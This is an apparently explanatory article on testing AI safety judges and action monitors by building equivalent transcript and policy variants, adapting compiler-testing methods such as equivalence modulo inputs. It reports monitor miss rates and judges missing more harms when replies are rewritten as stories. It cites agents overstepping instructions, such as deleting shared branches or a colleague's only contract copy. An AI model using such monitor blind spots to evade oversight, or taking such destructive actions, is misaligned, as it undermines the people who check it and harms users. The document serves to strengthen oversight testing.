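# Testing AI safety judges and monitors with equivalent variants of the same transcript

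## What are safety judges and monitors, and why is it hard to tell when they are wrong?

Companies that build AI models now use other AI models to check them. The checking model may read a chatbot's reply and label it harmful or harmless, or read a command that a software agent is about to run and decide whether to block it. People can do this work, but not as much of it as companies need. A safety benchmark may contain more than 20,000 prompts, and a programmer who supervises a coding agent by hand may face hundreds of permission requests a day.

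The checking models also make mistakes, and these are hard to find. A tester must know the right verdict to recognise a wrong one, and most of what these models read has no recorded right verdict. Software engineers faced this problem long ago, especially with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. They devised a method called equivalence modulo inputs (EMI), which produces variants of a program that must all give the same output on a chosen input, so a difference in output points to a compiler bug. It seems AI safety judges could be tested in a similar way, by changing a detail that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes.

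### Three kinds of judge

A safety judge is an AI model or classifier that labels a reply, or the whole transcript of an agent's run, as safe or unsafe. The transcript contains the user's request, the agent's reasoning text, its tool calls and their results, and the final reply. The judge often also receives a policy, the written rules it has to apply. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) write this as v = J(π, τ), where the judge J takes a policy π and a transcript τ and returns a verdict v, either SAFE or UNSAFE. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder, and the agent deletes a colleague's only copy of a contract. Under a policy that forbids destroying other people's data, the judge should return UNSAFE, even if the agent's final reply is polite.

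Published safety scores depend on such verdicts. OpenAI stated that graders based on large language models (LLMs) determine GPT-5's "not_unsafe" score, which measures how often the model avoids output that breaks company policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leads with a similar figure, the safe completion rate, and cautions that readers should generally not compare scores across older cards, partly because the graders change. An ensemble of evaluator models produces the safety grades in MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, and the consortium offers these grades to help organisations make decisions. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) points out that LLM judges also help to select training data and to decide whether to deploy a new model or prompt.

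A refusal classifier decides only whether a model declined a request. Given a request for a phishing email and the reply "I can't help with that", it should return "refused". If the reply apologises but then supplies the email, it should return "complied". In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) took 97 harmful requests, produced 1,836 altered versions, and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with the altered one. Human reviewers confirmed 19. The other 293 were not all classifier errors, because reviewers also rejected cases in which the alteration had changed the request's harmful intent. Still, relying on the classifiers alone would have meant reporting about sixteen times as many failures as the reviewers confirmed.

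An action monitor reads what an agent does and allows, blocks or flags it, in many systems before the action takes effect. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the tools' output. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The monitor should block this command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. OpenAI's Codex has a counterpart called Auto-review, which uses a second Codex agent, described by OpenAI as having a narrower job, to approve or reject single actions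 that cross a security boundary. If an action monitor wrongly allows a bad command, the command runs, and if it wrongly blocks a good one, the agent loses time and has to find another route.

### The missing answer key

Testers describe a judge's errors with two fractions:

- false-positive rate = harmless items marked unsafe ÷ all harmless items
- recall = unsafe items marked unsafe ÷ all unsafe items

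Anthropic reports that its monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, which is its false-positive rate. On 52 real actions where the agent overstepped its instructions, the monitor missed 17%, so its recall was 83%. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. The monitor works in two stages, and the fast first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

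Neither fraction can be calculated until somebody has decided which items are harmful. In software testing, a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour is called a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. The difficulty of obtaining one is called the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. A sorting program is an easy case, because a tester can check that the numbers are in order and that none is missing. No comparable check can determine whether the instruction "clean up old branches" authorised a deletion on a shared server. Barr and colleagues write that a person is the last resort when automation fails.

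Human labelling is expensive, and there are few examples of the most important cases to label. Anthropic's set has only 52 dangerous actions because an agent had to attempt each one in a real session, and someone then had to capture and label it. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 17% miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports 97.6% recall on severe cases for the company's internal misalignment monitor, based on 21 real transcripts. Public collections are larger but still fairly small. Weng and colleagues used R-Judge, which has 571 labelled records, and the 1,476 safety transcripts in another benchmark, ASSEBench.

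One remedy is to create synthetic dangerous cases, as OpenAI does for Auto-review because its own traffic contains too few real ones. But synthetic cases may be easier to catch. Anthropic's monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, about a third of its miss rate on the real oversteps. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, so the gap can't be attributed to synthesis alone. Still, the gap is reason enough not to treat 5.7% as the monitor's general miss rate.

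Labels are also open to dispute. Each ASSEBench safety transcript has one human label under a strict reading of the rules and another under a lenient reading, and Weng and colleagues count about 10% of the benchmark as ambiguous on that basis. On 63 transcripts that OpenAI's labellers considered borderline severe, the recall of the company's monitor fell to 69%, but it is unclear from that figure alone whether the monitor was weaker or the labels were looser. Scores can mislead even when a company grades its own model under its own policy. GPT-5.5 appeared less safe than its predecessor on hateful content, scoring 0.868 against 0.943, but OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy does not prohibit.

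Ordinary users' decisions are an even less reliable standard for checking a monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters swapped in one plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and designed the study, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the gap may be narrower in ordinary use. But the company also found that its real users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests habit more than scrutiny. That matters for OpenAI's measure of how convenient Auto-review is, which compares the reviewer's decisions with actions that users had approved, because agreement with people who approve nearly everything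 is weak evidence that the approvals were right.

The experiment with the testers did have a trustworthy answer key, because the experimenters had put the dangerous command in the test themselves.

### Why a high score on a fixed set is not enough

Suppose a tester does have good labels, and a judge agrees with 93% of them. That figure measures agreement only on those items as they appear in the test set. It doesn't directly measure how the judge would respond to the same content in a different form. Ludwick and Hsiao note that this limit applies to any aggregate agreement score.

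Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this on four openly available safety judges in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 model replies with human labels, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite each reply as a bullet list, a news report or a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the old labels. The new labels for the story versions all matched the old ones, so the rewriting had not removed the harm.

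WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges, scored 93% on the originals and missed one of the 50 harmful replies. On the story versions it missed six, but its accuracy fell only to 91% because it also raised three fewer false alarms. The accuracy score therefore hid most of the increase in missed harms. The judge from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, missed eighteen, up from six on the originals. LLaMA Guard held up better, missing one fewer harmful reply than before but raising three more false alarms. The bullet lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. These counts are small and come from judges much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But fewer false alarms can offset more missed harms in the accuracy score of any judge, however strong.

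In *Style Over Substance* (2026), adding one decorative sentence to a reply changes 8% to 20% of some judges' verdicts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports inconsistent verdicts on translations and paraphrases of the same reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that a judge with a high score may not score as well on replies produced under attack.

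### Two ways to test without an answer key

Differential testing gives one input to several systems that ought to agree. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described its use on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. McKeeman found, for example, a compiler that failed when a number had too many leading zeros. If other compilers accept the same program, the disagreement shows the tester where to look, and the tester doesn't need to work out the correct output in advance. A computer can generate millions of test programs, and a person needs to examine only the few on which the compilers differ.

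When two systems give different outputs for the same input, one of them may have a bug, but the difference doesn't prove it. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler writer. In the expression f() + g(), for example, a compiler may run either function first, so if both functions print something, two correct compilers can produce different output. Similarly, when two safety judges read the same transcript under the same policy and return opposite verdicts, one of them is wrong if the policy settles the case, but on a borderline transcript it may not. Agreement is also weak evidence that the judges are right, since they can share a blind spot.

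Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester runs it on an input, changes the input in a known way, runs it again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) uses the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to tell whether the reported route is the shortest. But if the program gives 78 kilometres from A to B, it must also give 78 from B to A. If it gives 81, the tester has found an error without knowing the true distance. The rule that links the two runs is called a metamorphic relation. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues illustrate it with the sine function, where sin(x) must equal sin(π − x) for every x.

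For a safety judge, the changed input is a variant of the transcript. In the example of the agent that deleted the contract, a tester could rename the shared folder from "docs-march" to "march-docs" throughout the transcript. If the policy doesn't depend on the folder's name, both versions should get the same verdict. If the judge gives them different verdicts, that is called a flip. Setting aside random variation, a flip shows that the judge got at least one of the two wrong, though not which one. Nobody has to label either transcript to find this out.

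Random variation needs its own check, because a judge may give different verdicts on identical input. The rate at which it does this is called its noise floor. OpenAI, for example, ran its monitor ten times on each of the 21 severe transcripts, producing 210 verdicts. The monitor's recall was 97.6%, which means 205 hits and five misses. A transcript missed on every run would have produced ten misses, so at least one transcript must have received both verdicts.

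Metamorphic testing can miss errors too. A route program that reports 90 kilometres in both directions passes the test even if the true distance is 78, and a judge that returned SAFE for every transcript would pass because its verdict would never change. The relation being tested can also be false. Chen and colleagues note that their reversal test does not apply where connections run in only one direction. In a town with one-way streets, a correct program may well report different distances there and back, and the test would raise a false alarm. A tester can check a map for one-way streets, but whoever builds a transcript variant has to show that the change affected nothing relevant to the policy. Even a folder's name could matter if the user had written "delete anything except march-docs".

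## How does equivalence modulo inputs find compiler bugs?

Compiler testers can easily show that a change to a program doesn't matter. They run the program and record which lines execute. If a line never runs, deleting it can't change the correct output of that run. Equivalence modulo inputs uses this fact to test compilers.

### Why wrong code is hard to notice

A compiler can fail in two main ways. It may crash, in which case the programmer at least knows something went wrong. Or it may finish normally but produce machine code that does something different from the source code, which testers call a miscompilation or wrong-code bug. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from GCC, a widely used C compiler. The version in one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a short function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it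 returned 1 instead of 0, for "no".

When a compiler bug makes a program misbehave, the programmer sees only the misbehavior. Most programmers look for the mistake in their own code first, because popular compilers are very reliable. Le, Afshari and Su (2014) add in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* that ordinary testing can miss the error, since it may affect only a rarely used part of the program or appear only under certain compiler settings. A proof that the source code is correct doesn't rule out the error, because the compiler introduces it.

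Many miscompilations come from optimisation, where the compiler rewrites a program to make it faster or smaller. Each rewrite is safe only under certain conditions, and Yang and colleagues found that faulty checks of those conditions were the most common cause of the bugs they studied. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) cites studies in which the optimisers of GCC and LLVM (the software behind the Clang compiler) had more bugs than other parts of those compilers.

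### The definition

A tester would like to have many different programs that all do the same thing, and to check that the compiler treats them alike. But it is hard to generate programs that are equivalent on every possible input, and hard to check that they are. Le and colleagues therefore ask for less. Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo an input set I if

P(i) = Q(i) for every input i in I.

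They may give different outputs on any input outside I.

Suppose a program P calculates postage. It charges €4 for a parcel and adds €10 if the parcel weighs more than 20 kg. The line that adds the surcharge doesn't run for a 5 kg parcel. If a tester deletes that line to make a program Q, both programs still charge €4 for 5 kg, so they are equivalent modulo the input set {5}. For a 30 kg parcel, P charges €14 and Q charges €4, but this doesn't matter because the test only uses the 5 kg input.

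The tester then compiles both programs. If Comp(P) is the machine code that the compiler produces from P, a correct compiler must satisfy

Comp(P)(i) = Comp(Q)(i) for every i in I.

If the two outputs differ, the compiler has miscompiled at least one of the programs.

This limited kind of equivalence is enough because the compiler isn't given the test input. Its machine code has to work for parcels of every weight, so the compiler must analyse and optimise the whole program, including lines the test never reaches. Deleting the surcharge can therefore change how the compiler optimises the rest without changing the right answer for 5 kg.

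### How Orion works

Le and colleagues built a tool called Orion that applies this idea to C compilers. It starts from an existing program, called the seed, and works as follows:

1. Orion compiles the seed without optimisation and runs it on the chosen inputs. It saves the output and uses a standard tool, gcov, to record how many times each line ran.
2. It goes through the program's statements. For each statement that never ran, it makes a random choice to keep or delete it. The result is a variant.
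3. It compiles the variant at five optimisation levels, from none to the most aggressive, for both 32-bit and 64-bit machines.
4. It runs each compiled version on the same inputs and compares the output with the saved one. A difference points to a compiler bug.
5. It makes another variant and repeats the test. About eight variants per seed gave a good balance between speed and the number of bugs found.

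The tester has to be careful about which code counts as unused. In an algebra program called Mathomatic, gcov marked the first line of a loop as never executed, although a line inside the loop had run. Deleting the whole loop would have changed the program's behaviour and caused a false alarm. Orion therefore deletes a statement only if nothing nested inside it ran either.

### A bug in Clang

One of Orion's seeds came from GCC's test suite. The program passes a set of values to a function, which runs ten checks on them. If a check fails, the function calls "abort", which stops the program with an error. All the values are correct, so none of the ten abort calls runs. Every compiler Le and colleagues tried handled this program correctly.

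Orion deleted five of the abort calls. When Clang compiled this variant for a 32-bit machine with optimisation on, the program aborted, although the values it passed were still correct.

The cause was a change in the function's length. Compilers often copy the body of a short function into the place that calls it, which is known as inlining. The original function was too long for Clang to inline, but without the five calls it was short enough. After inlining, two optimisations conflicted. The values were stored in three-byte records, and, as LLVM's developers reconstructed it, one optimisation read a record with a single four-byte operation. The other treated this as an illegal read past the end of the record and left out the instructions that stored the values there.

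The deletion exposed this bug but did not cause it. When Le and colleagues told Clang to inline the function in the original program, that program failed too. The developer who fixed the bug called it "very, very concerning".

In another case, Orion deleted statements that changed a variable inside a loop that never ran. With those statements gone, GCC moved a calculation out of the loop, wrongly treated it as an overflow, and produced a program that ran forever instead of stopping at once.

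### What Orion found

Le and colleagues tested GCC and LLVM for about eleven months on two machines. None of their seeds triggered a bug before Orion changed it. By March 2014 their reports stood as follows:

| | GCC | LLVM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 111 | 84 | 195 |
| Marked as duplicates | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Confirmed | 79 | 68 | 147 |
| Fixed (of those confirmed) | 56 | 54 | 110 |
| Confirmed: wrong code | 46 | 49 | 95 |
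| Confirmed: compiler crash | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| Confirmed: very slow compilation | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The developers had not yet replied to the remaining 13 reports. Almost two thirds of the confirmed bugs were miscompilations, the kind that is hardest to notice. Bugs were rare. Le and colleagues estimate that they ran millions or tens of millions of programs, so each report took at least thousands of tests on average.

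The best-known earlier tool is Csmith, built by Yang and colleagues, which writes random C programs for differential testing. Each program prints a number calculated from the final values of its variables. If the number differs between compilers, the tester presumes that the majority is right. This worked well because Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes miscompiled valid programs.

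Orion can test a single compiler, while Csmith needs several. Csmith also has to avoid undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, where the C standard allows a compiler to do anything. The standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and avoiding them is a large part of why Csmith is about 40,000 lines long. Orion is only about 1,500 lines long, and deleting code that never runs can't introduce undefined behaviour if the seed has none.

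Csmith had found about 40 miscompilations in GCC over several years. Orion found 46 in under a year, after developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith exposed. This isn't a controlled comparison, and Orion depended heavily on Csmith, since all but four of its 195 reports came from variants of Csmith-generated programs. Orion seems to have made those programs more useful for finding bugs rather than replaced Csmith.

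### What the method depends on

The definition assumes that a program always gives the same output on the same input. A single difference between the variants' outputs therefore shows that something is wrong, and the tester needs no statistics. An AI judge's output can vary even when the transcript is the same (its noise floor), so a single difference isn't enough.

Equivalent variants also take almost no work to produce. The average Csmith seed had 4,590 lines, of which 1,327 never ran. A program with just 20 unused statements that Orion can delete independently has 2²⁰, or about a million, variants, and nobody has to inspect them to know that their output should stay the same. No tool like gcov can identify the parts of a transcript that should not affect a safety judge's verdict.

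A failing program of several thousand lines is of little use to a compiler developer, so Le and colleagues shrank it first. They used two existing tools, Berkeley Delta and C-Reduce, which remove pieces of a program as long as the failure remains. They ran the tools in turn until neither could remove anything more. Shrinking can introduce undefined behaviour, so they also checked the smaller programs with compiler warnings, code analysers and other compilers.

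This step limited what Le and colleagues could report. Orion found many output differences in variants of real open-source software, but that software is spread over many files and hard to reduce. They managed to reduce only one such case, a GCC crash on a variant of the compression program gzip. So the small number of reports from real software doesn't show that such software makes poor seeds.

Finally, developers had to decide whether each report described a new bug. Le and colleagues made sure that their reports had different symptoms, but 35 were still duplicates. They tested GCC more heavily than LLVM partly because GCC's developers replied faster, and they stopped testing Intel's compiler, ICC, because they had no direct contact with its developers.

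### Later tools

Orion can only delete code, so a seed with few unused lines soon runs out of variants. Le, Sun and Su (2015), in *Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation*, introduced Athena, which also inserts statements into the unused parts. It takes them from elsewhere in the seed and renames their variables to fit. Athena also favours variants that differ strongly from the seed. It measures the distance between a variant Q and its seed P as

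Δ(Q, P) = α·d(V_Q, V_P) + β·d(E_Q, E_P) − γ·|Q − P|.

Here V is the set of a program's blocks of code and E is the set of possible jumps between them. The function d gives the share of items that the two programs don't have in common, from 0 if the sets are identical to 1 if they share nothing. The last term penalizes differences in size, because very large variants take too long to compile and very small ones are less likely to reveal bugs. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts.

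Athena changes a variant step by step. If a change increases the distance, Athena continues from the new variant. If a change reduces the distance from Δ to Δ*, Athena continues from the new variant only with probability exp(σ(Δ* − Δ)), where σ is a positive constant, so it is less likely to accept a large fall than a small one. This procedure lets it make many changes in sequence without getting stuck.

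In 19 months Athena found 72 new bugs, all of which developers confirmed and 68 of which they fixed. Le and colleagues then ran Athena and Orion for a week on the seeds behind 15 of these bugs. Athena found 11 of them again and Orion found two. The test favoured Athena because it had originally found all 15, but the result suggests that deleting code isn't enough to find some bugs. Athena hit one of the bugs 2,660 times during that week, so the number of failed tests is a poor measure of the number of separate bugs.

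Changing only unused code has two further drawbacks. The compiler may remove that code early, which wastes the change. And if the compiler mistranslates the code, the output is still correct because the code never runs. *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (Sun, Le and Su, 2016) addressed both problems with a tool called Hermes, which changes code that does run. Hermes first records the values of each variable at selected points. If a variable g is always 8 at some point, Hermes can insert a block there that runs whenever g isn't zero. The block changes another variable, and the inserted code then restores that variable's old value, so the rest of the program is unaffected.

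Hermes found 168 confirmed bugs in 13 months, of which 76 were miscompilations. Athena could find only three of a sample of 28 bugs, even with many more variants per seed, though Hermes had found all 28. One of Hermes's 217 reports was invalid because a mistake in Hermes had introduced undefined behaviour into the variant.

The method also works where there is no single correct output. A shader is a small program that calculates the colour of each pixel on a screen, and the rules for shaders allow small rounding differences between graphics chips. Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers*, changed shaders in ways that should not visibly change the picture. One of their techniques gives the shader an extra input with two numbers, which are always 0 and 1. Code inside a condition that requires the first number to be larger never runs, but the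 compiler has to keep it because the numbers are supplied only when the shader runs.

Donaldson and colleagues couldn't require identical pictures because of the rounding differences. They compared the distribution of colours in the two images and flagged a variant only if the difference exceeded a threshold. A flagged variant could still be a false alarm, because some shaders are so sensitive to rounding that a harmless change can visibly alter the picture. People therefore had to look at the results. To shrink a failing case, the tool undid its own changes until only those needed for the failure remained.

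They reported more than 60 bugs, with at least one on each of the 17 combinations of graphics chip and driver they tested. One bug allowed a malicious web page to capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone. Google later bought the company that grew out of this research. *Putting Randomized Compiler Testing into Production* (Donaldson, Evrard and Thomson, 2020) reports that the work at Google added 122 bug-exposing tests to the official test suite for Vulkan, a graphics standard. Drivers must pass this suite before their makers can use the Vulkan name.

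### Do these bugs matter?

Most of the bugs Orion found came from randomly generated programs with parts randomly deleted. No programmer would write such code, so perhaps nobody would ever encounter the bugs. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), who have worked on similar tools, write that audiences at talks about this kind of testing often ask whether the bugs matter.

Le and colleagues concede that it is difficult to tell whether the bugs matter. They point out that developers fixed most of them, which often takes considerable effort. This is some evidence that the bugs matter, but developers might fix any proven miscompilation, even one unlikely to affect users.

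Le and colleagues' better evidence is a bug that also affected ordinary software. They reported a GCC miscompilation that Orion had found with a variant of a Csmith program. Other people later discovered that GCC was miscompiling mplayer, a video player, and filed their own report, which was marked as a duplicate because the two bugs had the same cause.

Developers of ordinary applications also independently reported at least eight of the miscompilations that Csmith had found. Three of Athena's bugs were linked to failures in compiling real software, including GCC itself. These are small fractions of the totals, but they probably understate how many of the bugs would have affected users. As Le and colleagues note, developers usually fix a reported bug quickly, which leaves little time for anyone else to run into it.

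*Compiler Fuzzing*, by Marcozzi and colleagues, sets out a stricter way to judge a bug's impact on an application. The researchers check whether compiling the application triggers the bug, how much the machine code changes as a result, and whether that change makes the application behave differently. A bug can be triggered and change the machine code without having any effect that a user would notice.

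Testers can also weaken the objection by choosing more realistic seeds. Donaldson and colleagues started from shaders written for real use, and their tool reduced each failure to a small change in one of them. Developers could then see that a program very close to a real one produced the wrong picture.

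## How can one build transcripts that must all receive the same verdict?

Le and colleagues' definition of EMI can be extended to safety judges in two natural ways, by treating either the policy or the transcript as the program. No published study seems to have applied EMI by name to safety judges, so neither extension has the track record that EMI has with compilers.

### Treating the policy as the program

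A clear enough policy determines a verdict for each transcript, just as a program determines an output for each input. The judge can be compared to a compiler, since both have to turn written text into the right result.

Let V(π, τ) be the correct verdict on transcript τ under policy π, as opposed to J(π, τ), the verdict that the judge gives. Two policies π and π′ are equivalent modulo a set of transcripts T if

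V(π, τ) = V(π′, τ) for every transcript τ in T.

A correct judge must then give the same verdict under both policies on each of these transcripts.

Orion deletes code that the test input never runs. The equivalent for a judge is to delete a policy clause that the transcript never triggers. If a policy has a clause about medical advice and the transcript only records a refund, deleting that clause can't change the correct verdict. If a policy has 12 such clauses and they don't refer to each other, it has 2¹², or 4,096, equivalent versions.

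### Treating the transcript as the program

The tester can also keep the policy fixed and change the transcript. Any policy p depends on some facts about a transcript and not on others. Let F_p(τ) be the list of facts that p depends on. Two transcripts τ and τ′ are equivalent under p if

F_p(τ) = F_p(τ′).

The correct verdict depends only on these facts, so it must be the same for both.

An equivalence class of transcripts is always defined relative to a particular policy, as equivalence between programs in EMI is defined relative to the test input. Two transcripts can be equivalent under a refund policy but not under a privacy policy, just as the two postage programs gave the same result only for light parcels.

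The condition is stricter than necessary, since two transcripts can both be unsafe for different reasons. But to use such a pair, the tester would have to work out both verdicts, which the method is meant to avoid. Orion is similarly strict, since it leaves every executed line unchanged.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that handles refunds under this policy:

1. The agent must confirm that an order is eligible for a refund before refunding it.
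2. The refund must not exceed the price of the order.
3. The agent must ask for the customer's permission before opening stored payment details.

A customer asks for a refund on order 4417, a kettle that cost €60. The agent looks up the order, calls a tool that confirms the order is eligible, refunds €60, and tells the customer. It never opens the payment details. The correct verdict is SAFE.

A tester can make four equivalent variants of this case:

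- Consistent renaming. The tester replaces 4417 with 5826 everywhere, from the customer's request to the final reply. No clause depends on the number itself. But if the tester misses one occurrence, the agent may appear to check one order and refund another, which violates clause 1.
- An irrelevant lookup. The tester inserts a call that retrieves the shop's opening hours, along with its result.
- A re-rendered tool call. The original records the refund as a tool name with a list of values. The tester writes it as a shell command instead: issue-refund --order 4417 --amount 60.
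- A pruned clause. The tester deletes clause 3 from the policy, because the agent never opened the payment details.

The tester should also make a near miss by moving the eligibility check to just after the refund. The agent still makes the same calls, gets the same results, and leaves the shop's records in the same final state. But it paid out before it knew that the order was eligible, so the correct verdict changes to UNSAFE, which makes this version a must-change control. A judge that returns SAFE for both versions has missed a violation, and one that returns UNSAFE for both has raised a false alarm on the original.

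| Version | Eligibility confirmed first? | Refund within price? | Payment details opened without permission? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | no | SAFE |
| Order renumbered | yes | yes | no | SAFE |
| Opening hours looked up | yes | yes | no | SAFE |
| Refund written as a shell command | yes | yes | no | SAFE |
| Clause 3 deleted | yes | yes | no longer matters | SAFE |
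| Check moved after the refund | no | yes | no | UNSAFE |
| Customer profile looked up | yes | yes | yes | UNSAFE |

If the policy had only clauses 2 and 3, moving the check would not change the correct verdict, so the altered transcript would belong to the same class as the original.

### Lookups that trigger a clause

In the last row of the table, an inserted lookup that seems harmless changes the correct verdict. If the tester inserts a lookup of the customer's profile instead of the opening hours, and the profile includes a stored card number, the agent has opened payment details without permission. This violates clause 3, even though the lookup changed nothing in the shop's records and the agent didn't use the result.

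Edits can also affect each other. With clause 3 deleted, the profile lookup is harmless. If the tester later reuses the edited transcript with the full policy, a judge that correctly returns UNSAFE will look wrong. The tester therefore has to recheck which clauses the transcript triggers after each edit.

Some policies allow almost no extra lookups. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for allowing or blocking an agent's tool calls. A language model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools needed for authentication, until the customer was authenticated. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed approval to check a flight's status.

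Yu and colleagues treat both rules as defects. Still, the authentication clause says "any action", so a judge that took it literally could object to a lookup inserted before authentication. A flip in that case might come from an unclear policy rather than a bad judge. It is safer to insert lookups after authentication and to choose a tool that the agent has already used without breaking a rule.

### Finding out which clauses matter

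Orion relies on gcov to record which lines ran. Three methods could do a similar job for policies, though none is as dependable.

The closest substitute is a rule checker, a program that applies the clauses to a transcript. For clause 1, it would go through the tool calls in order, keep a list of the orders confirmed as eligible, and check that list at each refund. It could also record every clause that applied. NOMOS works in a similar way. A language model proposes rules, fixed checks repair or reject the defective ones, and the remaining rules test each tool call in microseconds without a language model. The rules use facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent's mere claim that it has confirmed an order's eligibility doesn't count.

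Yu and colleagues also run the finished rules over recorded transcripts and count how often each rule would block each tool, much as gcov counts how often each line of code runs. They found one rule that would have blocked 95.9% of the calls to a tool in runs where the agent had completed its task properly.

But a rule checker covers only part of a policy. NOMOS ended up with 10 rules from 79 candidates for an airline's policy, and 5 from 53 for a retailer's. To find what these rules missed, Yu and colleagues compared them with a reference version of the policy's clauses. With the rules in force, 3 of the 116 airline calls that changed something still violated a reference clause, as did 40 of the 582 retail calls. NOMOS also checks only tool calls, so it can't enforce a clause about what the agent may say to a customer.

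A rule checker also has to apply one reading of each clause, and a judge might reasonably prefer another. Without the rules, 66.3% of the airline agent's state-changing calls violated the reference clauses, but this fell to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the clause on customer confirmation.

Another substitute is to replay the tool calls from both transcripts in a simulated shop and compare what happens. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, similarly counts two task descriptions as equivalent if they should lead to the same final state, such as the same booked meeting. Comparing final states works for testing whether an agent completes its task, but it would fail for the refund policy, because the near miss ends in the same state as the original. The tester would also have to compare the states at the moment of the refund.

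Finally, people or AI models can label each clause separately. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides such labels for 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, which contain 61,699 rules in total. Some of the rules are "distractors", which relate to the conversation's topic but are not triggered by anything in it. In one example, the user and a chatbot discuss location data, and the distractor prohibits recommending that someone publish exact coordinates. The chatbot never recommends this. Such a rule is like dead code in a program. Language models generated the benchmark, then other models cross-checked it and experts reviewed it twice.

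An AI model working alone is much less reliable at this. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models and guards tested, named exactly the right set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when they interacted, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. Accuracy on single clauses is higher, because one mistake anywhere in a policy counts as a failure. The policies average about 20 rules, so if mistakes were independent, 54% would correspond to about 97% accuracy per rule. Even then, a tester who relied on the model to prune a dozen clauses would often delete one that matters.

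### Clauses that depend on each other

Suppose the shop adds a fourth clause saying that the agent needn't confirm eligibility if a manager has approved the refund. If a transcript shows that a manager approved the refund and the agent skipped the check, the correct verdict is SAFE because the agent violated no clause. But if the tester deletes the fourth clause because nobody violated it, the skipped check becomes a violation. Before deleting a clause, the tester therefore has to ask whether the transcript triggers it, as well as whether anyone violated it.

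Zhang and colleagues include exceptions like this one, as well as conditional rules, which have the opposite effect. In one of their examples, an otherwise compliant reply becomes a violation because the user's question triggers a requirement for written consent. Deleting such a rule could change the correct verdict from UNSAFE to SAFE. The tester should treat a clause and everything that refers to it as one block, and delete the block only if the transcript triggers no part of it. Similarly, Orion may delete a statement only if nothing nested inside it ran.

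Pruning also needs its own must-change control, since a judge that ignores the policy will pass every pruning test. *LPG* (2026) describes a suitable one, which takes unsafe cases and deletes from the policy only the rules that they violate, so that the correct verdict changes to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its verdict in 64% of these cases, and in 82% with step-by-step reasoning turned on. DynaGuard-8B, a model built specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. These are small models, and the result may not hold for the strongest judges of late 2026, but the control is easy to run on any judge.

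### Where the analogy breaks down

A safety judge sees the policy and the transcript together, whereas a compiler never sees the test input. The judge can disregard clause 3 because the transcript shows that the agent never opened any payment details. Pruning therefore tests only whether irrelevant clauses distract the judge. They may well, since Zhang and colleagues designed their distractors to catch models that match rules by surface similarity. But Orion's success is not much evidence that pruning policies will expose as many errors.

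Policies are also written in ordinary language, whereas a C program's meaning is defined by a standard, and some policy clauses depend on nearly every detail of the transcript. If a policy tells the judge to consider "the full context" or whether the agent "acted in the customer's interest", it is hard to name a detail that certainly doesn't matter. The equivalence class may then contain little more than the original transcript. Equivalent variants are easiest to build for policies with specific clauses, like the refund policy.

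If a condition and the code that depends on it share a line, gcov can mark the whole line as executed even though part of it never ran. Orion then leaves the line unchanged, which loses a possible variant but doesn't raise a false alarm. A policy tester who isn't sure whether a transcript triggers a clause should likewise assume that it does and leave the clause unchanged.

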